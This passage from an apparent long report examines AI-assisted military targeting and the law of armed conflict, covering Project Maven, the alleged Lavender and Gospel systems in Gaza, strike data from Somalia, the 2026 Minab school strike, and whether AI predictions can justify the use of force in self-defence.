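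After a strike, staff assess the damage, and the next commander relies on their records to know how reliable the system is. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) investigated US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A senior technology official at US Central Command said at the time that computer vision had helped to find the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first told the investigators there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the official had described. Without knowing which strikes relied on AI, a force cannot calculate the system's error rate in combat.

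### Why proportionality is a judgement

Suppose the truck really is a launcher and a family of four lives in the house. Software can estimate the blast radius, the strength of the walls and the chance that the family is at home. The commander still has to decide whether four expected deaths would be excessive in relation to the advantage of destroying the launcher, and the two have no common unit of measurement. The advantage also depends on the situation. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city matters far more than destroying one that has run out of missiles, but a detector may give both the same label.

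The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock argues that AI systems are unfit to recommend answers to questions of proportionality because, as the Asser Institute (2023) summarises her conclusion, they lack the capacity for the contextual, qualitative and value-based judgements required. A camera can apply a speed limit, but proportionality is closer to the duty to drive carefully, where someone must weigh the circumstances and be able to give reasons. The commander makes that judgement before the attack, on the information reasonably available then, so the outcome alone does not determine whether the commander breached the rule.

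Some lawyers reply that armed forces could programme cautious limits in advance. A limit can be useful if it stops strikes that would otherwise go ahead, but staff may come to treat everything below it as lawful. Some militaries have used a casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from someone more senior. If the cut-off is five and the software predicts four, the strike may be approved without anyone asking whether destroying the target justifies four civilian deaths. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues that over-reliance on computational models can displace the judgement the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. The predicted number also looks more exact than it is, since "four" may be the best estimate within a range from none to ten.

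International tribunals have judged attackers by what a reasonably well-informed person in their position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Such a commander may rely on a machine for a vehicle's position, a count of people in a courtyard or a blast estimate, as commanders have long relied on maps and radar. But reasonable use of a detector's output requires some idea of how well it works on this kind of target in this kind of terrain. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert. A commander who knew that could reasonably send another drone to check a desert detection, but could hardly treat the detection as proof. If a well-tested system shows people entering a building and a commander ignores it because he distrusts computers, he also fails to make reasonable use of the information.

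### Twenty people and a thousand decisions

The time available limits how much of this checking attackers can do. The Pentagon's best-known staffing figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which drew on interviews and on observing an exercise. It reports that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps developed Maven through exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, with no enemy hiding among civilians.

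If 20 people match the output of 2,000, staff time per target has fallen by 99 per cent. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such technology his colleagues spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, removing all the gathering would save 97 per cent, so a saving of 99 per cent would also cut the time for analysis by two-thirds. Defenders of the system can say that most of the lost time was drudgery, but some of it would have been analysis. The figures are loose, and Cukor was not describing the 2003 cell in particular.

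According to Probasco, army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, where a decision is either choosing or dismissing a target. Airwars reports that Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then led the agency in charge of Maven's image analysis, said the system could already do this. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* calculates that the goal amounts to one decision every 3.6 seconds. That is the pace of the whole cell, whose members work in parallel, so the time each person has depends on how they divide the work.

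| Assumption, for a cell of 20 making 1,000 decisions an hour | Time available per decision |
|---|---|
| All 20 only review, with one person per target | 72 seconds |
| All 20 only review, with two people per target | 36 seconds each |
| Five review, while 15 handle weapons and communications | 18 seconds |
| One lawyer sees every decision | 3.6 seconds |
| One lawyer sees only the one in ten that goes forward | 36 seconds |

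Many of these decisions would be easy dismissals, which harm no civilians and leave more time for hard cases. Even so, nobody can look up old footage, consult a second sensor and weigh the risk to a family in 36 seconds. The 3.6-second figure describes an ambition, not the time anyone spent on a real strike, and wartime rates have been less extreme. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to CSIS. If a single cell of 20 had staffed that effort around the clock, it would have had almost 29 minutes of staff time for each target, and in reality many teams shared the work.

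### Lavender and Gospel

The most serious allegation of over-dependence concerns Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system they said identified suspected militants. According to Fortune (2024), it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate, and that they spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the person was a man. A companion system, Gospel, used machine learning to propose targets such as buildings. Another, Where's Daddy, reportedly tracked listed people until they went home to their families. According to a Lieber Institute analysis, this practice is hard to reconcile with distinction, proportionality and precautions.

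If the accounts are true and the 10 per cent error rate applies to the names on the list, about 3,700 people were listed wrongly. Checking that a target is male would remove only the women among them. Being male is not evidence of belonging to an armed group, so the check does not resolve the doubt that Article 50 addresses. Two of the officers also said that early in the war they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant, according to Guardian reporting quoted by The Washington Times (2024). A standing allowance of that kind replaces the judgement about each attack with a number set in advance.

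The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny the central claim. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports their statement that they do not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". The denial is partly compatible with the allegation, because a system that only scores people is formally a tool for analysts, and the officers complained that the analysts added nothing to the score.

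Accounts published later that month dispute the best-known detail, an officer's statement that he spent 20 seconds on each target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports the view of two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who describe Lavender and Gospel as a very preliminary part of the process. On their account, legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations more carefully in a "target room". The officer's statement as quoted by Airwars, that he spent 20 seconds "at this stage", is consistent with this. The Washington Times version, however, places the 20 seconds immediately before someone authorised the bombing. The disagreement is therefore partly about when the quick check took place, and the officer could have been truthful about his own work while knowing little about what happened afterwards.

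A later review would help only if the reviewers went back to the underlying intelligence. If they saw only a name that an analyst had already approved, they might have mistaken the analyst's 20-second check for a proper one. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. Similar accounts from six insiders are substantial evidence, but they do not show how the IDF handled most strikes.

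### Could AI make attackers more careful?

Supporters of AI-assisted targeting argue that the older methods work poorly. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to CSIS. Some of that footage will have shown civilians. Probasco describes the manual process as inefficient and prone to error at each handover. Joseph Votel, a retired US general, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people. Even according to the Lieber Institute article that warns of risks to disabled civilians, AI should be able to protect civilians without making operations less effective, often through decisions made well above the level of a single strike.

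Better tools can also increase what the law requires of attackers. If software can find yesterday's footage of a targeted house in ten seconds, checking it becomes a feasible precaution, and Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions. Users also sometimes monitor how well their tools work. Probasco recounts how soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

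Whether faster targeting improves compliance with the law depends on how a force uses the time it saves. Suppose a team used to spend an hour gathering data on each target and two minutes reviewing it. If software cuts the gathering to five minutes, the team could spend ten minutes reviewing each target and still handle four times as many. It could also keep the review at two minutes, or shorten it, and handle far more. The general who championed Maven judged its early progress by the efficiency of targeting, which rewarded speed. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* finds the promise of better compliance hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza, where faster targeting risked encouraging reliance on unverified output.

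### What happened in Somalia

Shabibi's study of Somalia, which Airwars and the Intercept published in November 2026, is the closest thing to a field test. US forces introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so the study could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures.

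| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed civilians at the earlier rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153. But with numbers this small, chance would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

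The study cannot show that Maven caused any of this. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. It also let less senior officers approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without AI. The study has no comparison group, such as a similar campaign under the same new rules without Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Bot Mutiny notes that the Intercept's article itself calls it nearly impossible to establish AI's role across a large enough sample.

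The counts are also contested. The Intercept (2020) reported that by February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade. In *US Forces in Somalia*, Airwars estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The low end is below the 104 deaths that the study counts in only four years, probably because the study includes every strike that anyone attributed to US forces. A different rule for including strikes would change the totals, but it could explain the rise only if it applied unevenly across the two periods.

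Still, the toll per strike did not fall. It might have, despite the looser rules, if early Maven had greatly improved precautions. But the software was crude. Its first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, according to Katrina Manson's book on Maven. They may have done better in Somalia, since they had trained on thousands of hours of footage from there. Results from 2018 and 2019 are weak evidence about the accuracy of the system that US forces use now.

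A higher death toll also does not prove that attackers broke the law more often. The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately, so a force that finds more than twice as many targets can kill more than twice as many civilians without any single attack becoming less lawful. Maven was meant to help forces find more targets and strike them sooner. If it succeeded in Somalia, it may have contributed to the deaths even if everyone who used it checked its output properly.

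## What part did AI play in the Minab school strike?

AI probably did not create the mistake that led US forces to strike a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. US records still listed the building as part of a naval base years after it had become a school. But people involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some staff trusted the Maven Smart System too much, which may have led them to miss a chance to catch the mistake.

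### The strike and its victims

The attack came on the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in the base. This suggests that someone had designated the building as a target, rather than that a missile aimed at the base missed.

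Counts of the dead differ. Amnesty gives 156, including more than 120 children. The UN mission gives 157, including 123 children, and Airwars (2026) gives at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Iran's figures are higher and less consistent. A background note by Amnesty International (2026) records an official total of 168. It also notes that Iran's judiciary announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren, but the judiciary's breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 adults, according to the American broadcaster KEYT. The figure of 168 children may come from mistaking the official total for a count of children. A July letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) uses a toll of at least 175, which would make this the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. News reports of "nearly 200" deaths exceed all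 these counts.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. He told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026).

### From human error to over-reliance

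The earliest accounts attributed the strike to human error. On 11 March, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in the New York Times article *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* that, according to a military inquiry's preliminary findings, US forces were attacking the adjacent base and hit the school through a targeting mistake. Officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and called the strike "human error in wartime" (quoted in Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

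A week later, Semafor published a fuller defence of the software. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. The base was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance, and had probably been on a list that the US military compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti's sources were former officials and people who knew parts of the campaign. They largely described how US forces normally handle such a target, so their accounts are weaker evidence of what anyone did about this particular building.

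The Los Angeles Times then reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the old entry remained and the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

On 7 July CNN reported that commanders did have a more general warning. According to Common Dreams' summary of the story, three unnamed people said that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list needed fresh vetting, and had bypassed them for "expediency". *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), an article for China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that two military databases had marked the information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use.

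Bloomberg's September investigation was the first of these reports to give AI a definite part in the strike. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site an IRGC facility and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, lists old intelligence and cuts to civilian-protection staff as the other main failures in Bloomberg's account. Its headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has not published the review and its investigators reportedly blamed several things.

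The Semafor and Bloomberg accounts conflict less than they seem to. If people put a site on a list, software that draws on that list can recommend the site to commanders years later. The accounts differ mainly on whether reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry, but they were anonymous, and officers whose command is under investigation have reasons to shift some of the blame to a contractor's software.

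| Claim | Evidence public by late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| The building had visibly become a school | Satellite images that outsiders can inspect |
| US missiles hit it | The UN mission's finding, and Cooper's statement that the attack "correlated" with a US strike |
| US records still listed it as military | Unnamed officials, speaking to several news organisations |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Three unnamed people, speaking to CNN |
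| Maven recommended the site and some staff trusted it too much | Unnamed people involved in the Pentagon review, speaking to Bloomberg |
| No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site | Bloomberg's reporting |

### Old intelligence

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story reprinted in the Oman Observer, describes other changes: the watchtowers near the building were gone, it had three public entrances, and there were play areas and a sports field painted on the asphalt. A play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Yuan writes that people are visibly playing in the yard in an image from December 2025. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business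 listings.

The target file already misidentified the school as a barracks, so the strike did not require an image-recognition model to make that mistake. The main US target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors reported long-standing faults in the system in 2020. At this stage the problem was too little automation, since a simple link between two databases could have carried the analyst's note to the people choosing targets. Staff also looked at the building several times without correcting the entry. In a letter, Senator Kaine's office complains that the department kept revalidating the school as a target after the analyst had raised concerns.

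If CNN's account is accurate, the commanders knowingly accepted a risk, because they learned that the target's data needed updating and approved the strike anyway. A planner who never received the 2019 note, by contrast, could have made an honest mistake. Overriding a correct warning from the databases would not be automation bias. It would resemble algorithm aversion, except that the commanders acted from haste rather than distrust.

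### More than 1,000 targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Klare cites a White House account that partly breaks down the 13,000 targets of the first 38 days. It lists more than 2,000 command-and-control, 1,500 air-defence and 1,450 industrial targets, together less than two-fifths of the total.

Because the building had been on file for years, the final review matters more than the rate of fire. According to Albergotti, human reviewers would normally check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If anything seemed odd, they could ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Target vetting, an optional procedure, tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for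 strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but the newspaper could not establish whether Central Command had used it.

CNN's sources explained how a check could have been missed. As Yuan summarises their account, Pentagon leaders pressed subordinates for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards. Short of time, analysts first updated the targets that most directly threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-tier targets, including the Minab site, still had old intelligence when the war began, some of it ten years old. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that staff also added hundreds of locations to the target list in the weeks before the attack.

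Updating the most dangerous targets first was sensible, but striking the others before anyone had updated them is much harder to defend. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare a recent image of a site with its file, checking 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or just over eight hours each for 20 people. Even at an hour per site, 100 people could finish in a ten-hour day. The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war, so commanders would struggle to argue that checking a fixed site was not feasible.

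AI's influence is also easiest to see here. Bloomberg's sources say Maven cut the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, but nothing in their account suggests that checking decades of old records also became faster. A force in that position can propose far more targets than it can verify, so its commanders have to decide whether to slow down.

### The cut in civilian-harm staff

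Before the war, on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon dismantled most of the units that worked to reduce civilian harm. Erfan, summarising Bloomberg, reports that it cut their staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Bryant, a former adviser to the civilian harm programme and a former special operations targeting specialist, told ProPublica that he could not help thinking about what might have been different.

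Whether the full team would have caught the mistake depends on what its job was. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* also reports a cut from ten people to one, but describes a unit that reviewed the outcomes of strikes and looked for patterns. A team with only that job could not have prevented a mistake on the first day. Bloomberg's account implies that the specialists would also have assessed sites before strikes. Even then, each of the ten would have had about 100 targets to assess, and the team might never have opened this file.

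Civilian-harm specialists would still have been more likely than an ordinary reviewer to notice the school. A reviewer asked to confirm that a known base is still a base can do so without looking closely at the building next door. A civilian-harm specialist starts by asking who lives, works or studies nearby, which in Minab they could have learned from public images.

### What staff expected of Maven

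According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's report, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. That would be an error of omission. It would also be a clear case of over-dependence if nobody had shown that Maven could do this check reliably, as seems likely.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers missed. Erfan interprets this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The update suggests that such a check was technically possible, but does not show that Palantir had promised one before the war. If the training or the display led staff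 to believe that Maven checked its own sources, Palantir and the Pentagon's trainers bear more of the blame than if staff assumed this on their own.

CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are hard to reconcile. If two databases had already marked the Iranian data as needing an update, staff did not need Maven to find that out. Perhaps senior officers saw the warnings and the people working in Maven did not. Or Maven may have shown the target without the warning, and gathering many sources on one screen would then have hidden the most important fact about this target. No public evidence supports either explanation.

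The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that ran inside Maven at the time, is even less clear. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Neither describes Claude handling the Minab file.

David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, as the Pentagon has not published its findings. He is probably right, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. But even if a person made the final decision, staff may have relied too heavily on the software.

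### The UN mission's finding and the US response

On 17 September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. Lotz quotes the mission's conclusion that the US "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible" to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

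"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal court needs to convict. At the International Criminal Court, it is enough to issue an arrest warrant but not to send a case to trial. The mission investigates but cannot convict anyone.

News reports differ on which crime the mission named. Lotz says it was launching an indiscriminate attack. So does Anzalone (2026), whose article *UN Report*, for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission directly. EconoTimes instead quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Anzalone also writes that the US intentionally targeted the school. This could mislead readers, because the mission's reasoning, as Anzalone quotes it, was that US forces meant to hit that building but had not properly checked what it was. The mission called this "beyond mere negligence" and concluded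 that the US had acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessly. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

The role of AI might affect the finding of recklessness, though not the finding that US forces failed to verify the target. Recklessness is easier to support if commanders bypassed explicit warnings, as CNN reported. If staff sincerely believed that Maven had screened the intelligence, they look careless rather than reckless, and over-dependence on AI would be a partial defence.

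The mission asked the US for information and meetings but received no reply. President Trump had initially blamed Iran. In June, according to Lotz, he said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made". Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Such use can make a school a lawful target, but the officials who described the inquiry to reporters blamed a targeting mistake.

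The Pentagon has been slow to publish the findings of its own inquiry. Independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official quoted by KEYT attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered a standard review of the intelligence. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

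### What would have happened without AI?

Without the software, the wrong entry would still have been in the database. US forces made a similar mistake with no such software in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after their databases failed to record that the embassy had moved. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, by the pseudonymous writer dolos, compares that bombing with Minab.

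AI may have affected when the strike took place. With slower tools, planners would probably have had fewer targets ready for the first day and would have started with the most dangerous ones. A lower-tier site might have waited several days. Analysts could then have rechecked it, and the classrooms might have been empty, since parents were already hurrying to the school when the missiles struck. This is the best argument that AI contributed to the deaths, and it holds even if nobody trusted the software too much. But it assumes that commanders would have accepted a smaller opening attack, when they could instead have assigned more staff or prepared for longer, as they did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

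More staff might also have missed the mistake, as earlier reviewers did, but a different use of AI could have had a better chance of catching it. Albergotti argues that software would be unlikely to make this error, because it can compare images and search public information about every site on a list. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. But an automatic check helps only if someone acts on it, and if CNN's sources are right, commanders had already received a warning from their databases and gone ahead.

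## Can an AI assessment justify the use of force?

An AI assessment can help a government find evidence of an attack, but it is weak evidence on its own. A state that uses force in self-defence must be able to show that an armed attack took place or, on a disputed view, was imminent. If the state is wrong, the fact that it reasonably trusted good software will probably not excuse it.

### The conditions for self-defence

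A government that acts on an AI system's warning will usually have no time to seek the Security Council's authorisation. Self-defence against an armed attack, under Article 51 of the UN Charter, is then the only exception left to the ban on force in Article 2(4). Customary law also requires that no peaceful measure would have dealt with the attack (necessity) and that the defending state uses no more force than it needs to stop or repel it (proportionality). Individual strikes are subject to a separate proportionality rule, so a lawful war of self-defence can include unlawful strikes.

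A software prediction of an attack is only part of what a government needs to justify force. Even if a neighbour is 90 per cent likely to attack, the government has to ask whether a telephone call, an emergency meeting of the Security Council or a public warning could prevent it.

### What the International Court of Justice asked for

The United States justified its use of force against Nicaragua as the collective defence of El Salvador, whose rebels it accused Nicaragua of arming. In the Nicaragua case (1986), the International Court of Justice accepted that some weapons had reached the rebels through Nicaragua until early 1981, but did not find enough evidence that Nicaragua's government was responsible for later deliveries. It also held that supplying weapons to rebels is not in itself an armed attack. The US action failed the test of necessity too, because it began months after El Salvador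 had beaten back the rebels' main offensive.

The judges cautioned that many press reports of the same fact may derive from one source, in which case they are worth no more as evidence than that source. The same caution applies to software that merges several streams of intelligence into one high-confidence assessment.

The Oil Platforms case (2003) was about attacks on American ships during the war between Iran and Iraq. In October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a US-flagged tanker, and in April 1988 the warship USS Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms after each incident. In court it offered images of the suspected launch area, expert analysis and witness statements about the missile. It also showed that other mines found near the one that hit the warship had serial numbers matching Iranian mines. The Court called the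 evidence on the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both Iran and Iraq had been laying mines. It also found the evidence on the missile insufficient.

The United States had to prove its case, and doubt counted against it. The Court also noted that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that destroying them had not been necessary. The Court described the test of necessity as "strict and objective", with no room for discretion. Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised her colleagues for never stating how strong the proof had to be.

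This standard is stricter than the reasonable-commander test for individual strikes. In Oil Platforms, the Court asked whether Iran had in fact attacked, not whether the United States had reasonably believed so. Some scholars argue that the law should excuse an honest and reasonable mistake about an attack. Unless courts accept that view, a state that strikes the wrong country because of an AI system's false alarm cannot justify the strike by pointing to the system's excellent test results.

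### How close must an attack be?

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether a state must wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence. The classic statement comes from Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, after British forces crossed into New York in 1837 and destroyed the Caroline, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Webster wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The International Court of Justice left the question open in Nicaragua because neither side had raised it.

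| View | When a state may use force | What an AI prediction could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading of Article 51 | Once an armed attack has begun | Nothing before the attack, though AI may help to detect it |
| Imminent attack | When an attack is about to happen and nothing else would stop it | Some of the evidence that it is about to happen |
| Last opportunity | When waiting would lose the last chance to stop a probable attack, even one that is not close | Possibly most of the evidence |

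Many developing countries defend the strict reading. In 2004 a panel of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted the second view but rejected force against more distant threats unless the Security Council authorised it. In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, endorsed a list of factors that includes how probable the attack is and whether there will be another chance to act. The United States has taken a similar position.

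The earlier a state is allowed to use force, the more its case depends on a forecast. Anyone can film tanks that have crossed a border, but a government that claims its neighbour will probably attack within six months may have little to show except the forecast and the data behind it.

### What a prediction adds as evidence

An AI system can be accurate on average and still reveal little about a particular case. Suppose a model is right about 95 per cent of troop build-ups because it has learned that nearly all of them end with the troops going home. Its accuracy comes from the ordinary cases, but the government needs to know whether this build-up is the exception. In January 2022, US officials told reporters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. This was evidence about that particular build-up, because an army on exercise has little use for so much blood, and a sceptic could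 dispute it without knowing statistics.

Other states must also be able to challenge the evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States showed the Security Council aerial photographs of the missile sites, which other governments could study. A probability from a classified model is much harder to examine. To let others check it, the state presenting it would have to disclose the model's training data, sensors and test results, all of which an adversary could exploit. If the state refuses, the other members of the Council can only decide whether to trust it.

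Secret intelligence could be just as hard to challenge before AI. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, described mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq to the UN Security Council. The claim rested largely on a single informant, known as Curveball, who had made it up. AI can add to the problem by attaching a number to a weak claim, which makes it look more exact.

Software is most useful when it finds evidence that people can check without relying on the software. If a model searches a million images and picks out twelve launchers being fuelled, the government can present the images, and it no longer matters much how the model found them. A prediction about what another leader intends cannot be checked in this way. It may still be useful in conflict forecasting, since diplomats do not need proof before they call another government.

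In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2019), Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray argued that governments would inevitably use machine learning to help decide whether, when and how to use force. They thought that algorithms might make some uses of force more accurate and easier to defend. But states could also misuse the systems by accident and make worse decisions, or abuse them deliberately to support aggression. The three lawyers therefore wanted governments to adopt safeguards before coming to depend on the tools. The benefits they described are most plausible for detection, where a state can check the output against something observable. They are less plausible for prediction, because interstate attacks are too rare and too varied to provide a large set of past cases for training or testing a system.

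### Why most alarms could be false

When attacks are rare, even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system examines 100,000 situations, of which 100 are real attacks. It detects 99 per cent of the attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other situations. It would raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. A leader who had heard that the system was "99 per cent accurate" and struck back at every alarm would attack without cause about ten times for each real attack.

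The answer changes a great deal with how common real attacks are:

| Real attacks among the situations examined | Real alarms per 100,000 situations | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |

An alarm therefore deserves more weight in a grave crisis than on a quiet day. But no government knows which row of the table describes its situation, and officials who already expect an attack will tend to choose the bottom row, where one alarm in twelve is still false.

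A second source helps much more if it is independent. If another system with the same accuracy but different sensors checks each of the 1,098 alarms in the first row, it will confirm about 98 of the real ones and 10 of the false ones. The share of alarms that are real rises from 9 per cent to about 91 per cent among those confirmed. A second system that used the same faulty data would hardly change the share.

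In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the alarm. Petrov relied on knowledge of how a war was likely to begin, which the satellite data did not include.

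### Does AI weaken restraint?

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international politics, argues in *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024) that AI could make leaders more willing to go to war even if humans keep the final decision. She warns that leaders may come to see the software as an agent that can bear responsibility, and so feel less responsible themselves. Predictions may also make a war against a future threat seem permissible. A leader who would never attack on a hunch might do so if a forecast put the chance of a future attack at 87 per cent, although the law on the use of force treats a distant threat the same way in both cases.

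Sceptics can reply that leaders have rarely needed AI to convince themselves that force was justified. The 2003 invasion of Iraq rested on confident human assessments that were wrong. A well-tested system might have produced a less certain assessment. In a 2024 post on the ICRC's blog, Erica Harper of the Geneva Academy suggests that AI might also deter states from starting wars of revenge or wars they cannot win. Harper gives Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait as an example of a war driven partly by grievance.

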